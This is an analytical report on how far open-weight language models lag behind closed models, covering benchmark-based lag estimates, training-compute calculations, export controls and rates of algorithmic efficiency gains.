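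The lag is therefore lowest on the day an open-weight model catches up, and it grows by a day each day until a better one is released. K3 started at 95 days. If no other open-weight model beat it before K3.1 Pro, the lag had grown to 195 days by 4 November, when it dropped to 64. The average over those 100 days was about 145 days, or nearly five months. This difference between release-day and average lags explains much of the difference between Raschka's figures and Epoch AI's daily averages.

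It also helps explain why people keep announcing that the gap is closing, since they discuss the lag most when it has just reached a low point. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, observed that every four to six months a new open-weight model sets off talk that open models are closer than ever (Lambert, 2026, *Open models in perpetual catch-up*).

The score gap, by contrast, widens at once when a closed developer releases a new leader. On 23 October, K3.1 Pro was available only through Moonshot's own service. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reported that Artificial Analysis expected the release of the weights to cut the score gap from 12 points to 3. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model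 Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the gap was back to 11 or 12 points by 4 December. Artificial Analysis sometimes revises this index, so the October and December figures may not be fully comparable. On the Progress Index, Claude Fable 5.2 led K3.1 Pro by 368 to 337 on 3 December.

### Why estimates for the same model differ

Kimi K3 was about one to six months behind closed models, depending on the method. scaling01 compared it with the closed models just above and just below it on two indexes. Counting from the model above gives a lag of 1.2 months on the Intelligence Index and 4.4 on the ECI, where K3's score was preliminary. Counting from the model below gives 1.6 and 5.3 months. scaling01 also fitted smooth trend lines to American and Chinese models, which were 2.9 months apart on the Intelligence Index and 6.1 on the ECI. Trend lines reduce the effect of when individual models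 happened to be released, but they also hide any real break in the trend.

The measured lag also depends on the starting date. scaling01 counted from K3's announcement, while Raschka counted from the release of the weights 11 days later. Raschka's choice is better for a question about open-weight models because nobody could download K3 before then.

The choice of tests has a larger effect. Agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and open-weight models have caught up fastest in coding. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, found that the lag on Artificial Analysis's coding index had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of its other benchmarks had grown moderately. An index weighted toward coding will therefore show a shorter lag. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that the lag ranged from 5 to 22 months depending on the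 task.

#### Public and private benchmarks

A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models were four to six months behind closed models on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Developers can see the questions in a public benchmark, or at least practise on very similar ones, whereas the organisation that runs a private benchmark does not share its questions.

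The method sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open-weight model passing it. For example, o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and R1 passed them in January 2025, so the lag for each was 4.3 months. The result uses about 110 such measurements. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around R1's release and has grown since.

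That conflicts with the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which put closed models' lead at less than a year and said it had narrowed since January 2025. The disagreement may partly depend on the starting point, because R1 was released that month and the lag was longer just before its release than just after.

The difference between public and private results most likely arises because open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to well-known tests. Epoch AI warns that this tuning may make its own estimate of the lag too low. Lambert (2026) gives a similar but milder explanation in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*. He presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones because they want to appear close behind. He notes that open-weight models are far behind on a few unusual tests, such as WeirdML,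 which sets unfamiliar machine-learning tasks, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2. But he also finds them unexpectedly strong on many obscure tests, and considers it naive to attribute their success to overfitting.

The eight-to-ten-month figure could be too high. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host Chinese models so that their questions stay secret, and a faulty installation can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. Some private tests are also only partly private. For example, OpenAI had access to some FrontierMath material, which could have helped closed models reach thresholds early. The comparison also used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, to judge which measurements to accept, and people overruled some of its decisions.

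Other specialised results fall between the two groups. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly, and six to seven months in cybersecurity.

#### Closed models that stay private

Every estimate so far compares open-weight models with publicly available closed models, but closed developers sometimes have better models that they haven't released to the public. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview for participants in its Glasswing project on 7 April 2026, two months before the general release of Fable 5, and its own employees had access to a version from 24 February. scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's ECI at 161, one point above Fable 5's.

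Amazon's Ergo shows how much the measured lag can depend on whether we count closed models that weren't yet public. Ergo came out 175 days after Fable 5, the first public model to reach Ergo's level. If Mythos Preview was at least as capable as Fable 5, Anthropic had a model of that level 238 days before Ergo came out, or 280 days before if we count from the start of internal use.

Developers of open-weight models also hold models back, which offsets some of this delay. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, point out that delays at closed developers are not new, since GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They put the comparable wait between Mythos and Fable 5 at about 114 days, assuming that training ended in mid-February. If closed developers have always waited several months, the true lag is longer than the lag between public releases, but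 it may follow the same trend.

scaling01 also made a forecast that is now possible to check roughly. Lags normally look backward, from an open-weight model to the date when closed models reached its level. A forward-looking lag starts from today's best closed model and asks how long others will take to match it. From the trend lines, scaling01 expected Chinese models to reach Mythos Preview's level around 7 March 2027, 11 months after its launch, with a 90% range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 on the Progress Index when its weights came out on 4 November. If the ECI shows the same order, Moonshot was already at or near Mythos Preview's level after seven months.

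### Steady distance or repeated catch-up?

In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Lambert estimated that open models had always been 6 to 18 months behind closed ones. He was surprised that the gap had not grown, since open developers have much smaller budgets. He expected the gap to grow because closed developers were moving into specialised work such as law and healthcare, where the training data are not on the public web. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he repeated that open models would not keep up in every area.

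His range is much longer than Epoch AI's, probably because he was judging usefulness in practice as well as test scores. He shortened his estimate after Kimi K3. In July 2026, Interconnects described the gap as having fallen from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five months.

Cloutier and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, instead see the lag growing and shrinking in cycles. They divide the history of language models into three eras and test each era's models on benchmarks that mattered at the time. In their account, each era begins when a closed developer finds a new source of improvement and leaps ahead. Other developers then work out what it did, partly through distillation, and close the gap.

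Cloutier and colleagues compare open and closed models across three eras and conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. In the first, which was about scaling up models, they give GPT-3.5 Turbo a combined score of 75.7 and Llama 2-70B 39.9. They date the end of that gap to Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024, nearly 17 months after GPT-3.5 Turbo's first release. The reasoning era began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. R1 started only 12.1 points behind, and its May 2025 update closed the gap 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. The third era, which is about agents, began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 passed that model after 4.8 months. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which had scored higher than Opus 4.5.

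The dated lags fit the broad pattern of cycles, but a steady lag with irregular release dates could easily produce them too, because a single missed or delayed release can move the lag by more than a month. Llama 3.1 came near the end of the scaling era and was 71 days behind. R1 came early in the reasoning era and was 130 days behind. K3 and K3.1 Pro came well into the agentic era and were 95 and 64 days behind.

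The halving is much less convincing. It depends on the 8.5-month figure for the reasoning era, and other measures give about half that. R1 scored higher than o1-mini on the ECI and came out 130 days, or 4.3 months, after it. Raschka's figure for R1 is also 130 days. In the agentic era, GLM-5.1 matched Opus 4.5 on the ECI after 4.4 months. By that measure, the catch-up time was about the same in both eras.

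The result also depends on which closed model opens the era, and with three eras, changing one opening model can create or remove a trend. Gemini 3 Pro came out six days before Opus 4.5 and scored 3.6 points higher on the ECI. No open-weight model outscored it until K3, after nearly eight months, although GLM-5.2 came within the margin of error a month earlier. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because it was the first agent that experts found reliable, which is a reasonable but subjective choice.

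SemiAnalysis acknowledges another weakness in its scores. K3 beat Fable 5 on its combined test, but its staff still preferred Fable 5 for daily work.

The paper reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released models every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third. A four-month lag therefore covered less than one closed release in the first era and more than two in the third. Users of open-weight models can be several versions behind even if the delay in months has not changed.

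The measured lag on public tests has mostly been between two and six months since mid-2024, with no clear long-term trend. On private tests, the lag appears longer and seems to have grown since R1. Either way, open-weight models would probably match a new leap by closed developers within a year. The main disagreement is about how much warning people would get. A steady lag would give them about as long as they had before R1, while a lag that kept halving would give them two or three months.

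### The forecast for 3 December 2026

Open models' lag on the Intelligence Index had been shrinking since summer 2024. In June 2026, Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, extended that trend in a straight line, which reached zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin presented the date half as a joke and explained why it might be wrong. Repeating the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks and averaging the results gave an almost constant lag of just under five months for the whole period.

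The lag had not reached zero by 3 December, when it was 93 days on the Progress Index. On the Intelligence Index, based on October scores, the first closed model to match K3.1 Pro was Claude Opus 5.5. 佘 dates the release of Opus 5.5 to September, which makes the lag between two and three months. That is close to the lag in June, when yaroslavvb put GLM-5.2 at 3.4 months behind on release. The flat average indicated the direction better, though five months was too high for either index.

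The straight line had two problems. Its downward slope depended heavily on late 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 was 9.8 months behind on yaroslavvb's version of the same data. On the ECI, V3 was only about three and a half months behind, so part of the later improvement may come from how poorly the Intelligence Index distinguishes between older models. Much of the decline also came from coding, where the lag was down to one or two months and could not fall much further.

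A lag of zero would also mean less than the forecast suggests, because an open-weight model only has to beat every public closed model on the day it comes out. Llama 3.1 statistically tied the best public closed model on the ECI in July 2024, but the gap opened again seven weeks later, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. In October, K3.1 Pro was three points short of the best public closed model.

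## How far does limited training compute hold open-weight developers back?

The open-weight record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 28 points between Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, mostly through models that used a fraction of Llama's training compute. It rose this much even though the companies that set open-weight records have much less computing power than the closed developers they follow, which is the usual reason for expecting open-weight progress to be gradual.

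### Estimating training compute

Developers rarely publish the number of operations in a training run, but a simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter in use. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which brings the total to about six operations per parameter for each token.

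The estimate counts only active parameters because most recent open-weight models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 each have 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, as *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026) notes for R1. DeepSeek's technical report puts V3's training data at 14.8 trillion tokens. V3's estimated training compute is therefore 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure. Using all 671 billion parameters would make the estimate 18 times too high.

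Llama 3.1-405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token because it is not a mixture of experts. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which again agrees with Epoch AI's figure.

Without token counts for Kimi K3 and Amazon's Ergo, the rule can give only a range. A plausible range runs from V3's 14.8 trillion tokens to the about 36 trillion implied by Epoch AI's estimate for Qwen3-235B, which has 22 billion active parameters. Moonshot AI lists 104 billion active parameters for K3, so its initial training would have taken between 0.9 and 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Ergo has 55 billion active parameters, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights, Reports Up to 2,200 Tokens per Second* (2026), so its range is 0.5 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. To match Llama 3.1's compute, K3 would have needed 61 trillion tokens and Ergo 115 trillion.

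The rule covers only the initial training. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, and developers disclose even less about it.

### Less compute, higher scores

The table gives Epoch AI's compute estimates for leading open-weight models, with Epoch's confidence labels. The ECI scores are from September 2026. Every model except DeepSeek-V4-Pro set an ECI record.

| Model | Released | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | Confidence | ECI |
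|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | Jul 2023 | 0.81 | Confident | 113.6 |
| Llama 3-70B | Apr 2024 | 7.9 | Confident | 122.6 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Jul 2024 | 38 | Confident | 129.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Sep 2024 | 7.8 | Confident | 129.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 3.3 | Confident | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 3.5 | Confident | 139.7 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Jul 2025 | 4.8 | Likely | 144.8 |
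| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | 4.2 | Likely | 146.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | 4.2 | Likely | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 5.8 | Likely | 148.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | 9.7 | Likely | 149.2 |

In the year from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, Meta increased its training compute 47-fold. Five months later, DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama 3.1 by four points with less than a tenth of the compute. V4-Pro scored 20 points higher than Llama 3.1 and still used only about a quarter of its compute.

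Training compute has been growing again since V3, but slowly. V4-Pro came 16 months after V3 and took 2.9 times as much compute, a growth rate of about 2.3 times a year.

### Comparison with closed models

Compute estimates for closed models are much less reliable, because their developers usually don't publish parameter or token counts. Epoch AI's May data contain no compute figure for most of the leading closed models of 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The scores below are also from May.

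| Closed model | Released | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | Confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 21 | Likely | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 33 | Likely | 142.0 |
| Grok 3 | Feb 2025 | 350 | Likely | 139.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | 380 | Likely | 137.7 |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 500 | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 66 | Speculative | 150.0 |

xAI's Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP. Extrapolating the trend gave about 30 such models by the start of 2027. That threshold is ten times V4-Pro's compute.

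Training compute predicts ability poorly when training methods differ. GPT-4.5 used about 100 times as much compute as R1 but scored two points lower. It also used nearly six times as much as GPT-5, if the speculative figure for GPT-5 is right, but scored 12 points lower. R1 and GPT-5 are reasoning models and GPT-4.5 is not, so a large part of the difference in scores probably comes from post-training.

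### What limits the next training run?

A training run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run. Nvidia's H100 can do about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. At 40% of that speed, matching V4-Pro's total training compute in three months would take about 3,200 H100s, and matching V3's would take about 1,100.

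Those numbers are small compared with the world's supply of Nvidia's newer GB200 and GB300 chips, which was about 3.4 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Electricity is not much of an obstacle at this scale either. If each H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, 3,200 of them need about 5 megawatts. Power becomes a serious limit for data centers with millions of chips, which need gigawatts.

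A company could also run the same chips for longer. Training for six months instead of three would double the compute, but at the recent rate closed models would gain another 3.5 points in the extra three months, and the company would be using methods three months older.

So a shortage of chips for the final run can't be the whole explanation. Most of a company's compute goes to other work.

#### Experiments and users

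Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spent most of their research compute money on experiments and other work besides final training runs. For Z.ai, Epoch AI took reported compute spending from the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025 and matched it to models released one quarter later, because companies spend the money months before a release. It then converted the models' training FLOP into dollars.

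A developer with a fixed compute budget has to cut experiments to enlarge its final training run. Suppose a company spends 20% of its research compute on the final run and 80% on experiments. Tripling the final run would halve the compute left for experiments, which the company needs to find out which methods will work at the larger size.

Serving users takes up chips that could otherwise be used for training. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so K3 needs 2.8 times as much arithmetic per token as V3. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets* contrasts this with R1, which was priced as a cheap substitute for closed models. Demand still exceeded capacity after the launch, and Moonshot paused new subscriptions. Publishing the weights eases the chip shortage because other companies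 can then host the model on their own chips, but the developer may lose revenue to them.

#### Money

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI spent even more. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, set open-weight records in 2026 with both GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2. A company with less than a tenth of Anthropic's compute budget could therefore lead the open-weight field, at least for a while. This comparison is weak evidence about Alibaba, which is far richer than MiniMax or Z.ai.

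Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects in mid-2026 that economic limits had not yet affected the scaling of open models in general. He expected Chinese developers to have trouble raising money first, possibly before the end of the year, and the effect on capabilities to appear three to nine months later.

#### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese chipmakers can't yet fully replace those chips. Chinese companies can still rent chips through foreign cloud services, and some chips are smuggled into China. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the compute gap between American and Chinese companies was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years. It was much less sure about the longer run, which depends on export rules, smuggling and China's own chip production.

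Training compute had already been growing more slowly in China than elsewhere. Epoch AI found that since late 2021, the compute of the ten largest models at each point in time had grown 2.9 times a year in China and 4.8 times a year elsewhere. At the Chinese rate, it would have taken two years to reach the level of the trend elsewhere, a gap of about eight times. The data end in January 2025, before R1. The result also depends somewhat on the fitted line, and another reasonable fit put the Chinese rate at 3.5 times a year.

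Export controls limit Chinese developers, whether or not they publish weights, but do not limit Meta, Google, OpenAI or Amazon, all of which have released open-weight models.

### How many points is extra compute worth?

To judge whether compute limits keep capability steps small, we need a rough estimate of how many ECI points each doubling of training compute adds. Models from the same family are useful for this because their developers trained them with similar methods. In the May data, Llama 3.1-8B used 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 115.5, while the 405B version used 3.8 × 10^25 and scored 129.1. Five doublings of compute therefore came with a gain of 13.5 points, or roughly 2.7 points per doubling.

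This estimate is crude. The interval for the 8B model is 16 points wide, and the same calculation gives quite different results for other model families, such as 1.3 points per doubling for Google's Gemma 2 and 6.0 for 01.AI's Yi. It still gives a rough idea of how much of the past progress came from compute.

DeepSeek's compute doubled about one and a half times between V3 and V4-Pro, which would add about 4 points, but the score rose by 16. More compute therefore explains perhaps a quarter of the gain, and less than 60% even at Yi's rate.

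Compute clearly accounts for much more of the improvement between Meta's earlier models. Llama 3.1 used 47 times as much training compute as Llama 2-70B, or about five and a half doublings, which would be expected to add 15 points. It did score 15 points higher, though the exact match is probably luck, because Meta's methods also improved during that year.

Kimi K3 seems to fall between these cases. If its initial training took 0.9 to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the extra compute since Kimi K2.5 accounts for 2 to 5 of the 9 points it gained. Moonshot AI attributes part of the improvement to better methods, which it reports made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as for Kimi K2. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Bank of America analysts thought K3 showed that large-scale initial training and architectural changes could still bring "step-change gains" despite China's compute constraints.

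### Why didn't the closed models' compute advantage widen their lead?

Lambert was surprised that the gap had not grown, especially from the second half of 2025 onward, when closed developers had far more compute for both training and research.

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the best open-weight model was Qwen3-235B Thinking. If GPT-5 took 14 times as much compute, it should have been about 10 points ahead at this exchange rate, but it was only 4 points ahead. Either the compute estimate for GPT-5 is too high, or Alibaba used its compute more efficiently, or Qwen3's benchmark scores overstate its ability. All three are plausible, and the data can't distinguish between them.

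It is easier to explain why closed developers' lead has not grown than to explain its size. If they always have ten times as much compute as open-weight developers, that gives them an advantage of about 9 points, however large both budgets become. The lead grows only if the ratio of compute grows. At the growth rates Epoch AI found up to January 2025, that ratio would rise by a factor of about 1.7 a year, adding only 2 points to the lead. Given the uncertainty in the score gap, that change would be too small to detect in a single year.

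Epoch AI finds that the gap in training compute has grown, though not dramatically. It guesses that the gap in total compute has hardly changed, but gives this guess little weight because total budgets are mostly unknown. It also lists reasons to expect a wider gap soon: American companies are building data centers that will each hold millions of chips, and the companies with the best models can run more copies of them to speed up their own research. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu, has suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening.

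### Do compute limits force gradual progress?

The argument for gradual progress is that open-weight developers can't suddenly get much more compute, because they have to raise money, buy scarce chips and test their methods at larger sizes, and that each doubling of compute adds only a few points. On this argument, new models should be only a little better than the last ones.

This is a good argument about one source of progress, compute, for an existing developer with a tight budget. A company that triples its compute in a year gains about 4 points, or less than four months of progress at the long-run rate. Even a tenfold increase in one step would add only about 9 points, or eight months of progress. That would be the largest step in the ECI record, but still far smaller than the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts looked for.

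Meta's training compute grew 47-fold between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, the largest increase so far, but Llama 3.1 raised the open-weight record by only 3.6 points. The gain was small because Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba had all released better models in the intervening year, so progress came in a series of small steps.

Meta's example also shows that the argument hardly applies to rich companies. Neither chip supply nor export rules prevent a closed developer from publishing a model it has already trained, and the resulting gain in open-weight capability would depend on which model it chose. So far, rich companies have held back their largest models. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5. The open model took an estimated 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored 9 points lower than GPT-5. In September 2025, Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only through its own service,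 although it had published the weights of Qwen3-235B. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Qwen3-Max took three times as much training compute as Qwen3-235B.

Amazon's Ergo fits the same pattern, with about half as many active parameters as K3. Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo beat Kimi K3.1 Pro by 65.4 to 58.6 on software tasks that Amazon took from its own businesses and kept out of the training data. K3.1 Pro still scored higher on eight of the nine public benchmarks in Amazon's comparison. Amazon evidently had the money and chips for a bigger model but chose to make a fast, cheap one.

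The argument is weakest for improvements that need little compute. R1, the largest step in the ECI record, came from additional training on top of V3. Epoch AI estimated R1's total compute at 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in its May data, 6% more than V3's, and at 4.0 × 10^24 in an older version, 21% more. At 2.7 points per doubling of compute, even a 21% increase would add less than one point, but R1 gained 6.6. Two months later, DeepSeek released an update of V3 that scored 4 points higher than the original, and Epoch AI's compute estimate was the same for both.

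Post-training may not always need so little compute. Andreas Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) explains that K3.1 Pro uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, for which Moonshot reported using substantially more reinforcement learning compute. As developers scale up this stage, limits on compute will restrict it too. But a newly discovered method can produce its first gains before anyone has put much compute into it, so a company that had been short of compute for years could still make a jump like R1's.

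## How much can better algorithms make up for missing compute?

Better methods and data have driven much of the recent progress in open-weight models. If they keep improving, a developer with a small budget can eventually match today's best closed models, and how soon depends on how fast efficiency improves. If efficiency improves mostly through rare large advances rather than a little every month, one of those advances could produce another jump like R1's.

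### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much training compute older and newer methods need to reach the same performance. The standard historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predict text. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, though the version published at the NeurIPS conference gave a wider 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. The estimate covers only initial training. Over the same period, growth in compute improved performance more than better methods did.

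In the 2025 paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Ho and colleagues took a different approach. They assumed that a model's ability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. Comparing small and large models from one family gives k. Any rise in ability that extra compute doesn't explain counts as a rise in b. Across three generations of Llama models k averaged 0.168, and among the best models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. This result is very sensitive to k. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold reduction a year, while Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold reduction. The full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

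Tracking the model that reached each score with the least compute gives much higher estimates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* does this with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and estimates that the compute needed for a given score halves every two months. But with this method, one company's wasteful training run can look like general progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would grow by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, in a year.

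In that essay, from February 2026, Anson Ho estimated that efficiency currently grows about tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy". Companies with more compute may also have better methods and data, so the effects of each are hard to separate, and one critic's correction could reduce the growth rate in the 2024 paper by a factor of up to nine. Still, several approaches give growth of at least a few-fold a year. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on a broad knowledge test, which implies growth of two- to fivefold a year.

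### Steady improvement or a few large advances?

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that algorithmic efficiency has improved steadily and exponentially for a decade. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives some support for the average rate. It compares the fall in training compute with the fall in the price of running open-weight models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, and both imply that efficiency grows about threefold a year. But a straight line fitted to ten years of data gives only an average rate, so it doesn't show whether the underlying advances were frequent or rare.

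The largest estimates are also hard to reconcile with the changes developers made. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency grew tenfold a year, V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Epoch AI points out that the two models' designs don't look different enough to explain such a large gain.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade to measure how much compute each one saved. Most cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so the innovations together achieved only a 7.9-fold improvement, compared with the 21.7-fold improvement predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

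Before 2017, leading language models were mostly LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time. Transformers, which replaced them, can relate any token in a passage directly to any other. Their advantage over LSTMs grew with compute, from about eightfold in the smallest comparison to 29-fold in a larger one, and to 352-fold when extrapolated to 2023 budgets. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, under which developers increase model size and training data in equal proportion instead of putting most extra compute into size, also helped more at large scale. It added a factor of 3.7. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the two advances account for 88% of the 3,360-fold total improvement that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed.

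This could explain how a few inventions produce a smooth trend. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 at today's budget and 30 at next year's. An analyst who compares each year's best model with the old method will see efficiency triple, although nobody has invented anything new. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes the mistake of treating one method's growing advantage as a series of further discoveries. Whether an analyst finds any progress at all can depend on the comparison. In Gundlach and colleagues' calculations, the same series of modern models gains 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with ordinary Transformers.

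The exact shares are uncertain because the 2023 figures are extrapolated from much smaller models. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a record-setting open-weight model. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data.

Data may matter more than model design. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) combined public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold over the period, and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The combined gain was only 1.57-fold a year. The models were very small, though, and small models probably benefit most from careful filtering. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found a similar gain of 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed.

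*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the highest score that models typically reach with a given amount of initial training compute, based on about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to earlier models still described later ones well, while the limit in mathematics kept rising. Gains at fixed compute therefore seem to differ a lot between skills.

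The evidence favors the view that AI software has improved through a few large advances in model design and training, alongside more gradual improvement in data. The most recent large advance was reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a 2025 finding that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. A smooth average over a decade is therefore poor evidence that the next improvement in open-weight models will be small.

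### What a single pair of models shows

In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 142.2, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released 93 days earlier and scored 142.0. Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth of Claude's 3.3 × 10^25.

Three months of better algorithms can't explain the eightfold difference. An eightfold gain every 93 days would compound to about 3,500-fold a year, so most of the difference between the two companies must have existed already or come from something other than algorithms.

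The inputs may contain errors. Anthropic has not published Claude's compute, and both scores have intervals about nine points wide. If doubling compute adds roughly 2.7 ECI points, a true difference of 2.7 points between the models would halve or double the ratio. DeepSeek may also have had better data, focused more on popular benchmarks, or trained on outputs from stronger models, whose training compute is missing from the total. The total also excludes the compute a model uses while answering, so longer reasoning can make a model's training look more efficient.

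The ECI may also miss some of the capabilities Anthropic gained from its compute. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better on a software-engineering benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and worse on a benchmark with images.

The ratio also depends on which closed model is chosen for comparison. Grok 3, released the same month as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used 88 times as much compute as the updated R1 and scored three points lower. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Pairs like these support the view that leading open-weight models use very roughly a tenth as much compute as leading closed models, but they don't measure how quickly algorithms are improving.

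### How long a lag would a compute deficit cause?

Suppose a closed developer's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, and an open-weight developer always has 1/k as much. The open-weight developer is then where the closed one was when its effective compute was k times smaller. Over a lag of L years the closed developer's effective compute grew by G^L, so G^L = k. Taking logarithms gives:

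lag in years = ln(k) ÷ ln(G)

If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, G is 12. A tenfold deficit then causes a lag of 2.30 ÷ 2.48 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months. By the same formula, a four-month lag, Epoch AI's average for early 2026, would match a deficit of only 2.3-fold.

The estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year comes from older models and leaves out post-training. Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold. For compute, Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A dollar also buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year, so fourfold growth in operations is still a reasonable, slightly cautious input. Eli, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, used 6.3-fold for efficiency and 4.5-fold for compute. The table shows the results for these rates, including both ends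 of Ho's interval.

| Yearly growth of compute | Yearly growth of efficiency | G | Lag from a tenfold deficit | Deficit matching a four-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 2× | 8 | 13 months | 2.0 |
| 4× | 3× | 12 | 11 months | 2.3 |
| 4.5× | 6.3× | 28 | 8 months | 3.0 |
| 4× | 10× | 40 | 7.5 months | 3.4 |
| 4× | 50× | 200 | 5 months | 5.8 |

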